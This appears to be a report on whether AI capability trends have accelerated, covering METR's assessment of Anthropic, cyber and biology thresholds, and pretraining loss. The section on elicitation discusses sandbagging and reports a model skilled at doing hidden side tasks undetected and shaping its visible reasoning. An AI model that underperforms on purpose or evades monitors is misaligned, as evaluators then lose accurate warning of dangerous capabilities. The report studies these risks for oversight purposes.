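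In METR's main analysis, the AECI had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat that interval as a rough probability distribution, there is about a 40% chance that the true ratio is above 2.

Brinsa explains that the interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR tried other assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these assumptions fitted the data about equally well. Gregory Lewis's objection that AI capability has no reliable scale therefore matters a lot in practice here. A ratio of 1.1 would mean that progress has hardly sped up, and 2.9 that its pace has nearly tripled. The benchmark data alone aren't enough to tell where in this range the true ratio lies.

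Including models from all developers lowered the ratio to 1.4. METR suggested two possible explanations. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later improvement. Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do, in which case its own models' scores could be the better guide to its progress.

METR based its overall judgement on more than the AECI. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did from March 2024 to October 2025, though a multiple near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them. AP (2026) made the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier. METR was uncertain how far gains on tasks with clear answers carry over to open-ended work.

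Outsiders can't check most of the case for that judgement. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information and removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers move faster. The redacted material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Much of it had several plausible interpretations, even for people who saw it.

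Bot Mutiny reports two further limits on the assessment's independence. Partway through, Anthropic cancelled a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One member of METR's team had also declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed that member's work.

### A jump or a new slope

The Opus 4.7 figures make it possible to work out what a one-off jump would do to the slope ratio. Suppose the old rate is $b$ points a year, the model at the breakpoint was on the old line, and the newest model is $e$ points above it after $\Delta$ years. The average rate since the breakpoint is $b + e/\Delta$, so

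$$\text{slope ratio} = 1 + \frac{e}{b\,\Delta}.$$

With $b = 13.6$ and $e = 5.8$, the ratio starts high and then falls, whereas a lasting doubling keeps it at 2.

| Months since the breakpoint | Ratio after a one-off jump of 5.8 points | Ratio after a lasting doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 2 |
| 6 | 1.9 | 2 |
| 12 | 1.4 | 2 |
| 24 | 1.2 | 2 |

Anthropic's April range of 1.86 to 4.3 was weak evidence of a lasting change in slope, because a single jump would produce a similar range with breakpoints six months and six weeks earlier. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of larger models, and argues that progress might slow again once Anthropic's use of computing power returned to its trend. It also suggests that Anthropic may optimize more heavily for its internal benchmarks, which would inflate the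 score.

If a single jump of this size were the only change in the trend, the slope ratio measured between October 2025 and a year later would be about 1.4. A line fitted to all the scores could give a ratio of about 1.6 if the jump came partway through the year. METR's estimate of 1.9 is higher than both, though its interval includes 1.6. If the frontier rose at 1.9 times the old rate for a year, it would end about 12 points above the old line, which is twice the jump at Mythos Preview.

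The unreleased models are the main evidence that the slope changed. Mowshowitz grants that someone looking only at public models could reasonably argue for a one-time jump at Mythos Preview followed by progress at the old rate. But the internal models' scores kept rising too fast to fit that explanation, and METR also thought these models made a lasting change more plausible. METR could date them correctly because it knew when models became available to most employees. If an analyst had dated older models by their public release and the newest ones by their internal release, the switch would have made the trend look steeper. Anthropic, for example, was using Mythos Preview internally six weeks before it published the model's system card.

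The evidence now favours a new slope, possibly with a jump at the start. Scores from a few more frontier models would be a good test, since the effect of a jump on the slope ratio should keep shrinking as models are added.

### How much of the acceleration AI caused

METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thought other factors probably played a larger part in late 2025, when the acceleration began. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the explanation, as Lorica (2026) also reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. That counts against compute as the cause of the whole year's acceleration, but one unusually large model could still have contributed to the first jump.

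If Anthropic is now progressing at twice the old rate, 80% of the extra progress equals 0.8 of the old rate. The company would be progressing at 1.2 times the old rate without AI's contribution, and at 1.8 times if AI were the only change. The policy requires only that AI plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so METR's guess would meet that condition even though AI alone would not have doubled the rate.

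The staff did not agree on the cause. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now tried far more of them. Another said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

The blogger nostalgebraist suggests instead that Anthropic adopted reasoning training later than its rivals. Epoch AI found that reasoning models brought both a one-off jump and a faster trend across the industry, so if nostalgebraist is right, part of Anthropic's acceleration could be a delayed version of the industry's acceleration in 2024. The lower ratio for all developers fits this account, and METR warned that an unusually slow period before late 2025 could make the later rise look too large.

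However, a boost from catching up should be temporary. Progress was still fast a year later, and METR judged that AI was the main reason. It based this judgement partly on redacted evidence, so outsiders can't tell how well it answers the objection.

The policy's baseline is the fastest sustained rate, not the average, so a slow period is less likely to lower it. Suppose the old average of 13.6 points a year combined two equally long periods, one at 11 points a year and one at 16.2. A new rate of 1.9 times the average, or 25.8 points a year, would be only 1.6 times the faster rate. If the faster period covered at least three model generations, its rate would be the baseline, and Anthropic would be well short of a doubling.

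#### How much faster researchers would have to work

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) asks how much AI would have to speed up researchers to double overall progress. In the policy's example, computing power and efficiency each triple in a normal year, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling progress would mean two years of gains in one, or 81-fold. If computing power keeps growing at the same rate, efficiency must rise 27-fold, which is three times its usual rate of improvement. Cotra's own range for the required speedup is two to three times.

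Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, labour has to speed up by the square of that figure, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when progress is faster, which brings Cotra's estimate to about ten times. In informal Slack polls in October, Anthropic's staff put their own speed-up at about twelve times.

A small model shows how much depends on the weight given to labour. Let $u$ be the speed-up of researchers' work and $a$ the weight of labour in finding efficiency gains. If efficiency accounts for half of normal progress and experimental computing power grows as before, then

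$$\text{slope ratio} = \frac{1 + u^a}{2}.$$

Cotra assumes $a = 0.5$. Anthropic estimated in April that a doubling needed about ten times the observed fourfold productivity gain, which corresponds to an $a$ of about 0.3.

| Speed-up of researchers' work | Slope ratio if $a = 0.5$ | Slope ratio if $a = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 12 times | 2.2 | 1.6 |
| 40 times | 3.7 | 2.0 |

With either weight, the fourfold gain reported in April is too small for a doubling, which supports Anthropic's conclusion at the time. The twelvefold gain reported in October is enough only with Cotra's weight. Even then, the resulting estimate may be too high, because the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. METR treated the Slack polls as very loose evidence. Redwood Research's doubt about the earlier survey also applies to them, because someone who finishes coding tasks twelve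 times faster doesn't necessarily do everything else twelve times faster.

### Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold

Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concludes that Anthropic has already crossed its threshold. The company was more cautious in a filing for its stock-market listing in early November, writing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder and the company's responsible scaling officer, agreed with much of METR's assessment in a post that Brinsa quotes, but wrote that it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up the research.

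The condition about causes is easier to settle because it requires only a plausible link to AI. METR's guess of 80% indicates more than a plausible link, despite the large uncertainty. The condition about the rate has close to even odds of being met. The AECI alone gives about a 40% chance that the ratio is above 2, before allowing for the choice of models, the scale or a slow baseline. METR's redacted evidence apparently supported a similar central estimate, since most of the team settled on "around twice".

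The policy's wording, "observe or expect", favours Cotra because an expected doubling counts. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Someone who accepts an estimate near 2 and expects further acceleration should therefore expect a doubling. Anthropic can reply that "may imminently meet" expresses a possibility, not an expectation. The distinction is fair, but it is a narrow one to rely on when the threshold is supposed to trigger early.

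Under the previous section's rule, a 40% probability that Anthropic has crossed the threshold justifies acting as if it has whenever another quarter's delay would do more than 1.5 times as much harm as taking the extra measures needlessly. Better logs and outside review probably meet that test easily, while the costs of very expensive security projects need a closer look.

### The delay in practice

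The table counts the months from October 2025, METR's date for the change, to each public statement.

| Date in 2026 | Public statement | Months since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic reports an upward bend and attributes it to human research | 6 |
| 9 June | Anthropic places Mythos 5 on the expected trend | 8 |
| August | Anthropic puts the speed-up of its research below 2 | 10 |
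| September | Anthropic estimates a speed-up of at least 1.5 | 11 |
| Early November | Anthropic states that it may imminently meet the threshold | 13 |
| 5 November | METR estimates a doubled rate and thinks AI is the main cause | 13 |

Anthropic therefore took about six months to report a bend, and another seven months passed before anyone publicly judged that progress had doubled mainly because of AI. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, a detector with data from about sixty models a year found a doubling within two to three months, but Anthropic's frontier series gained only a few data points in the whole period.

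Counting from October 2025 may overstate the delay for the threshold itself, because AI probably wasn't the main cause of the acceleration at first. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the models of 15 July had plausibly crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", although the risk of catastrophe from them was low. METR's publication came a little under four months after that date, so if the models had crossed the threshold by then, the public warning had a lead time of about minus four months. A detector that triggers only once progress has doubled can't give a positive lead time for a threshold that is itself a doubling. An earlier warning would have to come from the part of the policy about what Anthropic expects.

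Better statistics would have shortened only part of the delay. Anthropic's private August report put the estimate just below 2, nearly three months before the public learned of it. The policy requires a risk report only every three to six months, and the report's data can be up to 30 days old. Anthropic must publish an additional analysis within 30 days if an internal model poses significantly greater risks from automated research than any model it has publicly analysed. The 30 days begin only when Anthropic determines that the model poses such risks.

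## Whether trend breaks come before cyber and biological thresholds

Unlike Anthropic's threshold for automated research, most capability thresholds are levels of ability. A model crosses one when it becomes able to do something dangerous, however quickly it got there.

### Crossing dates

Suppose an index stands at $y$ points and rises by $b$ points a quarter, and experts expect a dangerous capability at level $L$. If the rate holds, the wait in quarters is

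$$w = \frac{L-y}{b}.$$

The example series stands at 108 after the fourth quarter. At the old rate of 2 points a quarter, it would reach 140 in quarter 20 without any break. Instead, growth doubles to 4 points a quarter after the fourth quarter, and the series reaches 140 in quarter 12. The break comes eight quarters before the crossing, and nothing unusual happens to the series as it passes 140. The developer learns from the alarm only that the crossing date has moved.

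The new date is less certain than the old one was, because the analyst has little data on the new rate. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise in each gain, all of it from uneven progress, and let $n$ be the number of gains since the last break. The estimated rate then has variance $\sigma^2/n$, and over $w$ quarters this error adds $w^2\sigma^2/n$ to the variance of the forecast. Uneven progress still to come adds $w\sigma^2$. Dividing by the rate turns points into time, so the standard deviation of the crossing date is about

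$$\frac{\sigma}{b}\sqrt{w + \frac{w^2}{n}}.$$

After a break, $n$ starts again from 1. With $\sigma = 1$ and the new rate of 4, the formula gives these values in quarters:

| Gains seen since the break | Crossing 2 quarters away | Crossing 8 quarters away |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.6 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

For the distant crossing, the uncertainty just after a break is 2.5 times what it would be with five years of data.

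The formula also assumes that the analyst knows a break has occurred. After quarter five of the example, the two-way Bayesian comparison put the probability of a change at 37%. The index was then at 113 and would take 13.5 quarters to reach 140 at the old rate, or just under 7 at the new one. The weighted average is 11 quarters, which matches neither case. A developer that needs two years to build its safeguards and plans for the average would finish on time if growth had not changed, but too late if growth had doubled.

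### How the frameworks define the levels

Estimating a crossing date requires a number for $L$, but the frameworks define their levels in words. Anthropic's scaling policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one covers AI that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use known weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. The higher one covers AI that can replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds, when a well-funded team would otherwise need one to develop a new weapon. The baseline is a world with only the AI models of 2023.

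The policy has no cyber threshold. Anthropic instead grades cyber ability in tiers, and the second tier covers a model that can run whole operations by itself and develop new attack methods. In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5, was getting close to that tier and applied its safeguards anyway. OpenAI's Critical level for cyber also covers attacks without human help.

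Some frameworks include lower levels that serve as warnings, such as OpenAI's High level, which is below Critical, and Google DeepMind's alert thresholds. In biology, Anthropic sets "benchmarks of notable capability" for individual tests. One test, which 57 people from the leading edge of the US job market have taken, asks a model to predict and design RNA sequences from a small set of measurements. The first benchmark is the 75th percentile of those people's scores, and the second is their top score. Anthropic calls the test an early indicator and says that doing well on it is necessary but not sufficient for designing new biological sequences. Mythos Preview passed the first benchmark in April but not the second.

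Anthropic also takes precautions before it is sure that a model has crossed a threshold. It has difficulty telling whether a model has passed the lower biological threshold, so it treats its recent models as if they had. It judged Mythos 5.1 to be below the higher threshold but still gave it wider biological safeguards than weaker models have. These precautions in effect create a buffer without a numerical alert level.

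The thresholds can also change. On 26 May 2026, Anthropic revised its higher biological threshold. The earlier wording covered a model that could "significantly help" expert-backed teams make weapons far more destructive than COVID-19. Anthropic had conceded in April that, read literally, this already applied to many models, because they made such teams more productive. The new threshold is stricter in requiring that the model replace a rare specialist, but broader in including weapons that are only as destructive as COVID-19. A forecaster who had estimated a date for the old threshold would have to make a new estimate.

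### Growth in cyber time horizons

Hacking tasks have clear outcomes, so evaluators can score many models on the same tasks and track the scores over time. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested frontier models since November 2023. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) put average success on apprentice-level cyber tasks at 50%, up from just over 10% in early 2024.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) also measures a cyber time horizon, the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. Models must find and exploit weaknesses in self-contained systems, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task. To set task lengths, AISI timed human experts on over a third of the tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had a horizon of 16 minutes.

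A separate analysis, *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* (2026), uses a 50% success rate. The table compares both with AISI's calculation from METR's software tasks.

| Series | Slower estimate of doubling time | Faster estimate of doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, cyber, 80% success | 8 months (estimated November 2025) | 4.7 months (since late 2024, estimated February 2026) |
| *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, 50% success | 9.8 months (since 2019) | 5.7 months (models since 2024) |
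| METR, software, 80% success | None given | 4.2 months (since late 2024) |

In both cyber series, the faster rate is about 1.7 times the slower one. This is close to the slope ratio of 1.85 that Epoch AI found for its general index in 2024, but neither cyber ratio strictly compares the rates before and after a break. AISI's two numbers are successive estimates, so the change between them combines any real acceleration with the effect of adding new models. In the other series, the slower rate is an average since 2019 that includes the fast recent years, so the true ratio is probably larger.

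The analysts also chose 2024 as the start of the faster rates rather than estimating a break date from the data. The cyber results therefore support an acceleration at roughly the same time as the general one, but they can't show which came first.

AISI checked how much its 4.7-month estimate depended on any single model. Leaving out one model at a time gave doubling times between 4.1 and 5.0 months. That is reassuring about the past rate, but the range says little about the next model. Suppose a forecaster had started from Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes and asked when a model would reach eight hours. With doubling time $D$, the wait is

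$$D\log_2\frac{480}{16} \approx 4.9\,D,$$

or 39 months with AISI's November estimate and 23 with its February one. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025. Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced about six months later, solved all six of AISI's tasks of eight hours or more on every attempt. The comparison overstates the surprise if another model was already ahead of Sonnet 4.5, and AISI warns that its curve is not a forecast. Still, the error is far larger than the range of 4.1 to 5.0 months would suggest.

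GPT-5.5 also scored well above both of AISI's trends. AISI could not tell whether the two models were an isolated break or the start of a faster trend. Results from more models would normally show which, but AISI's longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and both models succeed on nearly all of the long tasks. Later models will score close to 100% in either case. AISI is building the harder tasks it needs to measure the new rate.

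### What moved first at Mythos Preview

Anthropic reported both the general acceleration and the cyber results in its system card of 7 April 2026. The card described a "striking leap" in cyber ability, including finding and exploiting unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Placing the breakpoint at an earlier model doesn't mean the acceleration could have been detected earlier, because the bend in the AECI depended on Mythos Preview's own score. In this case, the general index gave no advance warning of the cyber results.

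AISI's cyber series did show a change earlier. Its staff had estimated the faster doubling time in February, about two months before the announcement, but at first used the estimate only internally. A government that shortened its timetable then would have been right to expect faster progress but would have badly underestimated the next increase.

In hindsight, the general acceleration came first. METR dated it to October 2025, about six months before Mythos Preview, but did not publish that date until November 2026, too late for it to serve as a warning.

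By AISI's calculation, adding Mythos Preview to METR's software series shortened the doubling time since late 2024 only slightly, from 4.2 months to 4.0. The jump may have been larger in hacking than in software generally. But METR lacked tasks hard enough to measure Mythos Preview well, so an equally large jump in software might not have shown up in its series.

The April results may have been useful as a warning about later models from other companies. OpenAI made its announcement about Astra on 7 August, exactly four months after Anthropic's, so any developer that treated Mythos Preview as an alarm would have had about that long to prepare. But developers could tell without statistics that a rival had a model too good at hacking for general release, and OpenAI still had to pause work in August.

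Defenders such as hospitals and banks may have a little longer to prepare after an alarm based on closed models, because open-weight models, which attackers can download and run without the developer's safeguards, arrive later. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* puts GLM-5, an open-weight model, 5.7 months behind the closed frontier.

### Why biology has no usable series

The biological thresholds depend on how much a model helps people, so measuring it requires people. Anthropic's main evidence comes from expert ratings and uplift trials, in which some participants work with a model and others without it. Both methods are slow and expensive, so each produces only one result per model, for a few models a year.

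In one uplift trial, PhD biologists had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a known virus. Graders looked for 18 possible errors, each of which would make the procedure fail. Anthropic would consider an average below 1.8 errors notable.

| Group | Participants | Average critical errors |
|---|---|---|
| With Claude Opus 4.5 | 10 | 5.6 |
| With Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 6.6 |
| With Mythos Preview | 12 | 4.3 |

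The forecast depends heavily on which steps are used. The last step removed 2.3 errors, and at that rate the second model after Mythos Preview would pass the benchmark. At the average rate of both steps, 0.65 fewer errors per model, the fourth model would pass it. The groups were also small, and the Opus 4.5 group had four days to use its 16 hours, while the others had three.

Expert ratings can make gradual progress look like no progress followed by a jump, because a median on a five-point scale stays the same until enough experts change their ratings, then moves by half a point or a whole point. More than a dozen experts rated Mythos Preview's help from 0 to 4, where 2 means that it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means that it matches a world-leading expert. The median was 2, and no one gave a 4. For Mythos 5.1, the biology experts' median was again 2, although Anthropic's general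 index had risen in between.

Anthropic would take ratings of 4 from a third of the experts as a sign that a model might have reached the higher threshold. Even if none of 12 experts gives a 4, the true share who would could be as high as 22%, so a panel of this size can't show whether that share is rising steadily toward one third.

Automated biology tests are cheaper, but recent models have passed most of their benchmarks. On a set of virology questions with images, human experts average 0.22, while Opus 4.6 scored 0.48 and Mythos Preview 0.57. Anthropic later updated the test software. Opus 5 scored 0.59 on the old version and 0.55 on the new one, while Mythos 5 scored 0.56 and then 0.59. The update therefore changed each model's score by about as much as the gap between the two models.

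The criteria change too. In April, to reach "high concern" on a test related to DNA screening, a model had to succeed against every screening method for at least one of ten pathogens. By September, it had to do so for all ten. Anthropic now plans to drop the test because it doubts that a good score means a design would work in a laboratory.

The link between test scores and practical success is generally weak. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. Help from mid-2025 models made no significant difference to whether they completed a core set of tasks. The models may still have helped, because in a trial of that size with two equal groups, a real difference of up to about 16 percentage points could fail to reach significance.

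AISI's trends report was more worrying. According to the news site DIGIT, it found that AI systems outperformed PhD-level researchers on tests of scientific knowledge and helped non-experts succeed at laboratory work that would previously have been beyond them. Models may help novices with some procedures but make little difference to a longer set of tasks. In either case, a break in a knowledge benchmark would be poor evidence that novices had become more dangerous. The trial by Hong and colleagues measured something much closer to Anthropic's lower threshold, but its results came out more than half a year after the models it tested, so it too would have given a late warning.

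### Weak elicitation and deliberate underperformance

Elicitation means getting a model to perform as well as it can by giving it suitable tools, instructions and computing power. If evaluators do this badly for several models and then improve, scores will stay flat before jumping, even if ability rose steadily.

Benchmark scores can rise substantially without any change in the model. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons* reports that GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when researchers reran its failed tasks with a limit of 10 million tokens. That is 1.8 doublings, or ten months of progress at the recent rate, though part of the gain may come simply from the second attempt. Better tools can also raise scores. On a task that measures how much a model can speed up a piece of code, Opus 4.6 reached 190 times the original speed with Anthropic's standard tools. With experimental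 tools it reached 427 times, more than the 399 reached by Mythos Preview, a newer model.

Sometimes the cause is a mistake, as when Anthropic found that a bug had limited some models to a fifth of the text they could hold in memory during its research tests. In other cases, a newer version of the model has the same name. After its first report on Mythos Preview, AISI received a newer version that completed both of AISI's simulated network attacks, including the second, which no model had completed before. An evaluator who tested each named model only once would have missed the change.

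Refusals can hide biological ability in particular. Developers train models to decline dangerous requests, so a model with better refusal training may score lower on a test of dangerous knowledge. Suppose five successive models could solve 40%, 50%, 60%, 70% and 80% of a test, but the second, third and fourth refuse 20%, 33% and 43% of the tasks they could solve. The first four models would each score about 40%. If the evaluator then tests the fifth model without its refusal training, the score jumps to 80%. A detector would report a break, although ability rose by 10 points with each new model.

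Anthropic uses versions without this training, which it calls "helpful-only", for several of its biology tests. The helpful-only versions of Mythos 5.1 still refused or underperformed on a small share of the tasks, though Anthropic thought the effect was too small to change its conclusions.

A model could also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's monitoring found no instance of it in Mythos 5.1. But the model was among the best Anthropic had tested at completing hidden side tasks without detection and at controlling what appears in its written reasoning. Anthropic takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor, which makes the absence of detected sandbagging somewhat less reassuring. Sandbagging would be worse for a warning system than poor tools, because evaluators could not remove it by raising a limit, and flat scores would look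 like evidence of safety.

Measuring a trend and deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold require different test set-ups. Trends can only be measured under constant conditions, so AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens even though this understates what models can do. It has allowed up to 100 million tokens in its simulated attacks and expects that results would keep improving beyond that, especially for recent models. To decide whether a model has crossed a threshold, evaluators need the best score they can get. They may miss the crossing if they keep only the constant series, but without that series they can't tell better models from better testing.

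### A general index as a trigger for fuller tests

Because uplift trials are expensive, Anthropic may skip them for models that do not advance its frontier. In June, for example, it judged that Claude Sonnet 5 did not. A general index such as the AECI can help Anthropic decide when to skip trials, because a model that scores no higher than one already tested is less likely to have a new dangerous ability. Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, which Anthropic described as comparable to Mythos 5 and on the trend since Mythos Preview.

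However, the score's 95% interval runs from 158.2 to 169.0, so the true value could be 7 points higher than the estimate, or about six months of progress at the rate before Mythos Preview. A general index can also miss a jump in a single skill, as the earlier hacking example showed. The index is therefore better used to require extra tests when it rises than to excuse a developer from tests when it doesn't.

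Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, doubts that even the full set of biology tests would give warning of a step change. He agrees with Anthropic that Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November, had not crossed the higher threshold. Graders estimated that matching the work of teams using Mythos 5.2 would take 15 working days without it, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5, but no team's report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz considers this another modest improvement and asks what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Forecasters cannot calculate a crossing date without knowing that number.

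He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the weaknesses that hold these models back, and is "not convinced that this methodology will catch that day in advance". The way the threshold is defined supports his doubt. Anthropic judged Mythos 5.1 to be below it because of weak original ideas, poor strategic judgement, misreadings of the literature and badly calibrated technical advice. A model that must replace a specialist is limited by its worst remaining weakness, while an index averages over all its skills. Fixing the last weakness could therefore move a model past the threshold with little change in its average score.

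However, Anthropic reports that better tools and instructions only partly corrected the failures in Mythos 5.1, and that the gaps in ideas and knowledge remained despite persistent effort. That makes a sudden fix to this model less likely. It is weaker evidence about the next model, which will be trained differently and may not have the same gaps.

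## Data that could show a change sooner

Mowshowitz's doubt about the biology tests applies to any series of scores from finished models, because a step change can be complete before the first score is available. Developers can collect earlier or more frequent data by scoring unreleased models, measuring how well a model predicts text during the first stage of its training, testing copies saved during that stage, and recording how much of their research AI does.

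### What monthly data would gain

Suppose a developer gets one point a month instead of one a quarter, and each point is as informative as before. Page's CUSUM rule then needs about as many points to detect a change but collects them three times as fast. The saving is a little less than threefold, because one false alarm in about ten years now means one in about 120 points instead of one in about 40. Going by the SAS tables, these are the average delays when growth doubles as in the example:

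| Noise | Delay with quarterly points | Delay with equally informative monthly points |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.4 months | about 2.3 months |
| 2 | 13.5 months | 6.4 months |

In the earlier scenario, the dangerous capability arrives six months after the change. With noise of 1, quarterly data points leave less than three weeks to prepare on average, and monthly points leave almost four months.

But a month's gain is rarely as informative as a quarter's. When growth rises from 2 points a quarter to 4, the average monthly gain rises by only two-thirds of a point. If the noise comes from uneven progress, its variance builds up in proportion to time, so a month has a third of a quarter's variance. The information in each monthly gain is then

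$$I = \frac{(2/3)^2}{2 \times 1/3} = \frac{2}{3},$$

compared with 2 for a quarterly gain. Three months of data hold exactly as much information as one quarterly point did, and the average delay stays at about five months. The analyst gains only by not having to wait for the quarter to end.

More frequent scores help more when the noise is measurement error, provided that the errors are independent. If $n$ scores have errors with correlation $\rho$, their average is as precise as the average of

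$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent scores. For three scores with a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.15, so the two extra tests add almost nothing.

### Unreleased models

Benchmark scores for unreleased models are the easiest data to add to an existing series, because they use the same scale. New scores become available whenever a developer finishes a model, but outsiders can see them only with the developer's permission.

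At Anthropic, such data raised the estimated slope ratio from about 1.7 to METR's 1.9 and were the main evidence against a single jump at Mythos Preview. Before its investigation, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz.

Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published newer data on 4 December. A Chinese account, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), lists these AECI scores:

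| Model | Status | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Released | 174.6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Released | 177.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Released | 179.4 |
| Internal model of August 2026 | Unreleased | 175.8 |
| Internal model of September 2026 | Unreleased | 181.8 |
| Internal model of November 2026 | Unreleased | 186.3 |

Anthropic seems to have refitted or rescaled the index since September, when Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0, so these numbers can be compared only with each other.

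By September, Anthropic had a model that scored higher than any Claude it had released by early December. From August to November, the best unreleased score rose by 10.5 points, while the best released score rose by 4.8, from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2. An analyst inside the company would have measured progress at more than twice the rate visible outside. But this comparison is weak because each group has only three models, and the 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 alone was almost 11 points wide, as large as the rise in the unreleased scores.

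Unreleased models may also add fewer independent points than they appear to. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) replotted METR's chart and noticed that two unreleased models had the same dates as released ones and scores only 1.6 to 1.7 points apart. dprkay took each pair to be different versions of one pretrained model. If so, the two scores in each pair share much of their error, and counting them as separate observations overstates the evidence. dprkay also found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate fit the data quite well. The unreleased models are evidence against a jump with no change in slope, but they leave the size of the slope change uncertain.

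Outsiders also had some evidence. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that Anthropic's break in late 2025 is visible in the ordinary ECI without any unreleased models.

### Pretraining loss

Developers train a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, one token at a time. Reinforcement learning then teaches it to solve problems and act as an assistant. Pretraining loss measures how well the model predicts text after the first stage:

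$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Lower is better, and a loss of 0.69 means that the model gives the right token a probability of about one half, on a geometric average. Researchers also call this quantity log-perplexity.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), published the company's losses on 22 November and proposed loss as a shared measure for safety standards. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, under which developers would commit to limits "based on perplexity and other measurements". They would not cross a limit until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to the current method of reading a model's written reasoning. Pachocki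 expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

Loss has advantages for early warning. It doesn't reach a ceiling as benchmark scores do, and a developer can measure it before reinforcement learning begins. It may also show a general improvement that no existing benchmark measures.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a bent line to OpenAI's figures for loss on a fixed sample of its own code. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. OpenAI's best unreleased model had a loss of 0.732 in November. At the new rate, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in two and a half months and 0.68 in four, compared with about 17 and 28 months at the old rate. If Pachocki is right about the range from 0.70 to 0.68, the break shortened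 the warning by more than a year, and the public learned of it nine months after it happened.

#### Two years of progress that loss missed

Kaplan's first objection to a limit on loss is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. 机器之心 gives the figures. Each company measures loss on its own text, so loss can only be used to compare models from the same company.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
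|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The three Sonnet models had nearly the same loss, but their AECI scores rose from 130 to 133 and then to about 140. A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's view that loss tends to show the least a model can do but not the most.

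Monitoring OpenAI's loss would therefore have missed the arrival of reasoning models, the clearest acceleration of 2024. In 2026, loss fell several times faster, but the ECI did not speed up nearly as much. An alarm based on loss in early 2026 would have correctly detected faster progress in pretraining, but so far it would have been a poor guide to general capability.

On 5 December, METR suggested a possible reason for the gap between OpenAI's perplexity and capability measures. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), models may differ in how well they use additional output. A model that predicts text better might therefore gain less from reasoning at length, which matters for benchmark scores. METR presents this as a hypothesis in a note it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual research.

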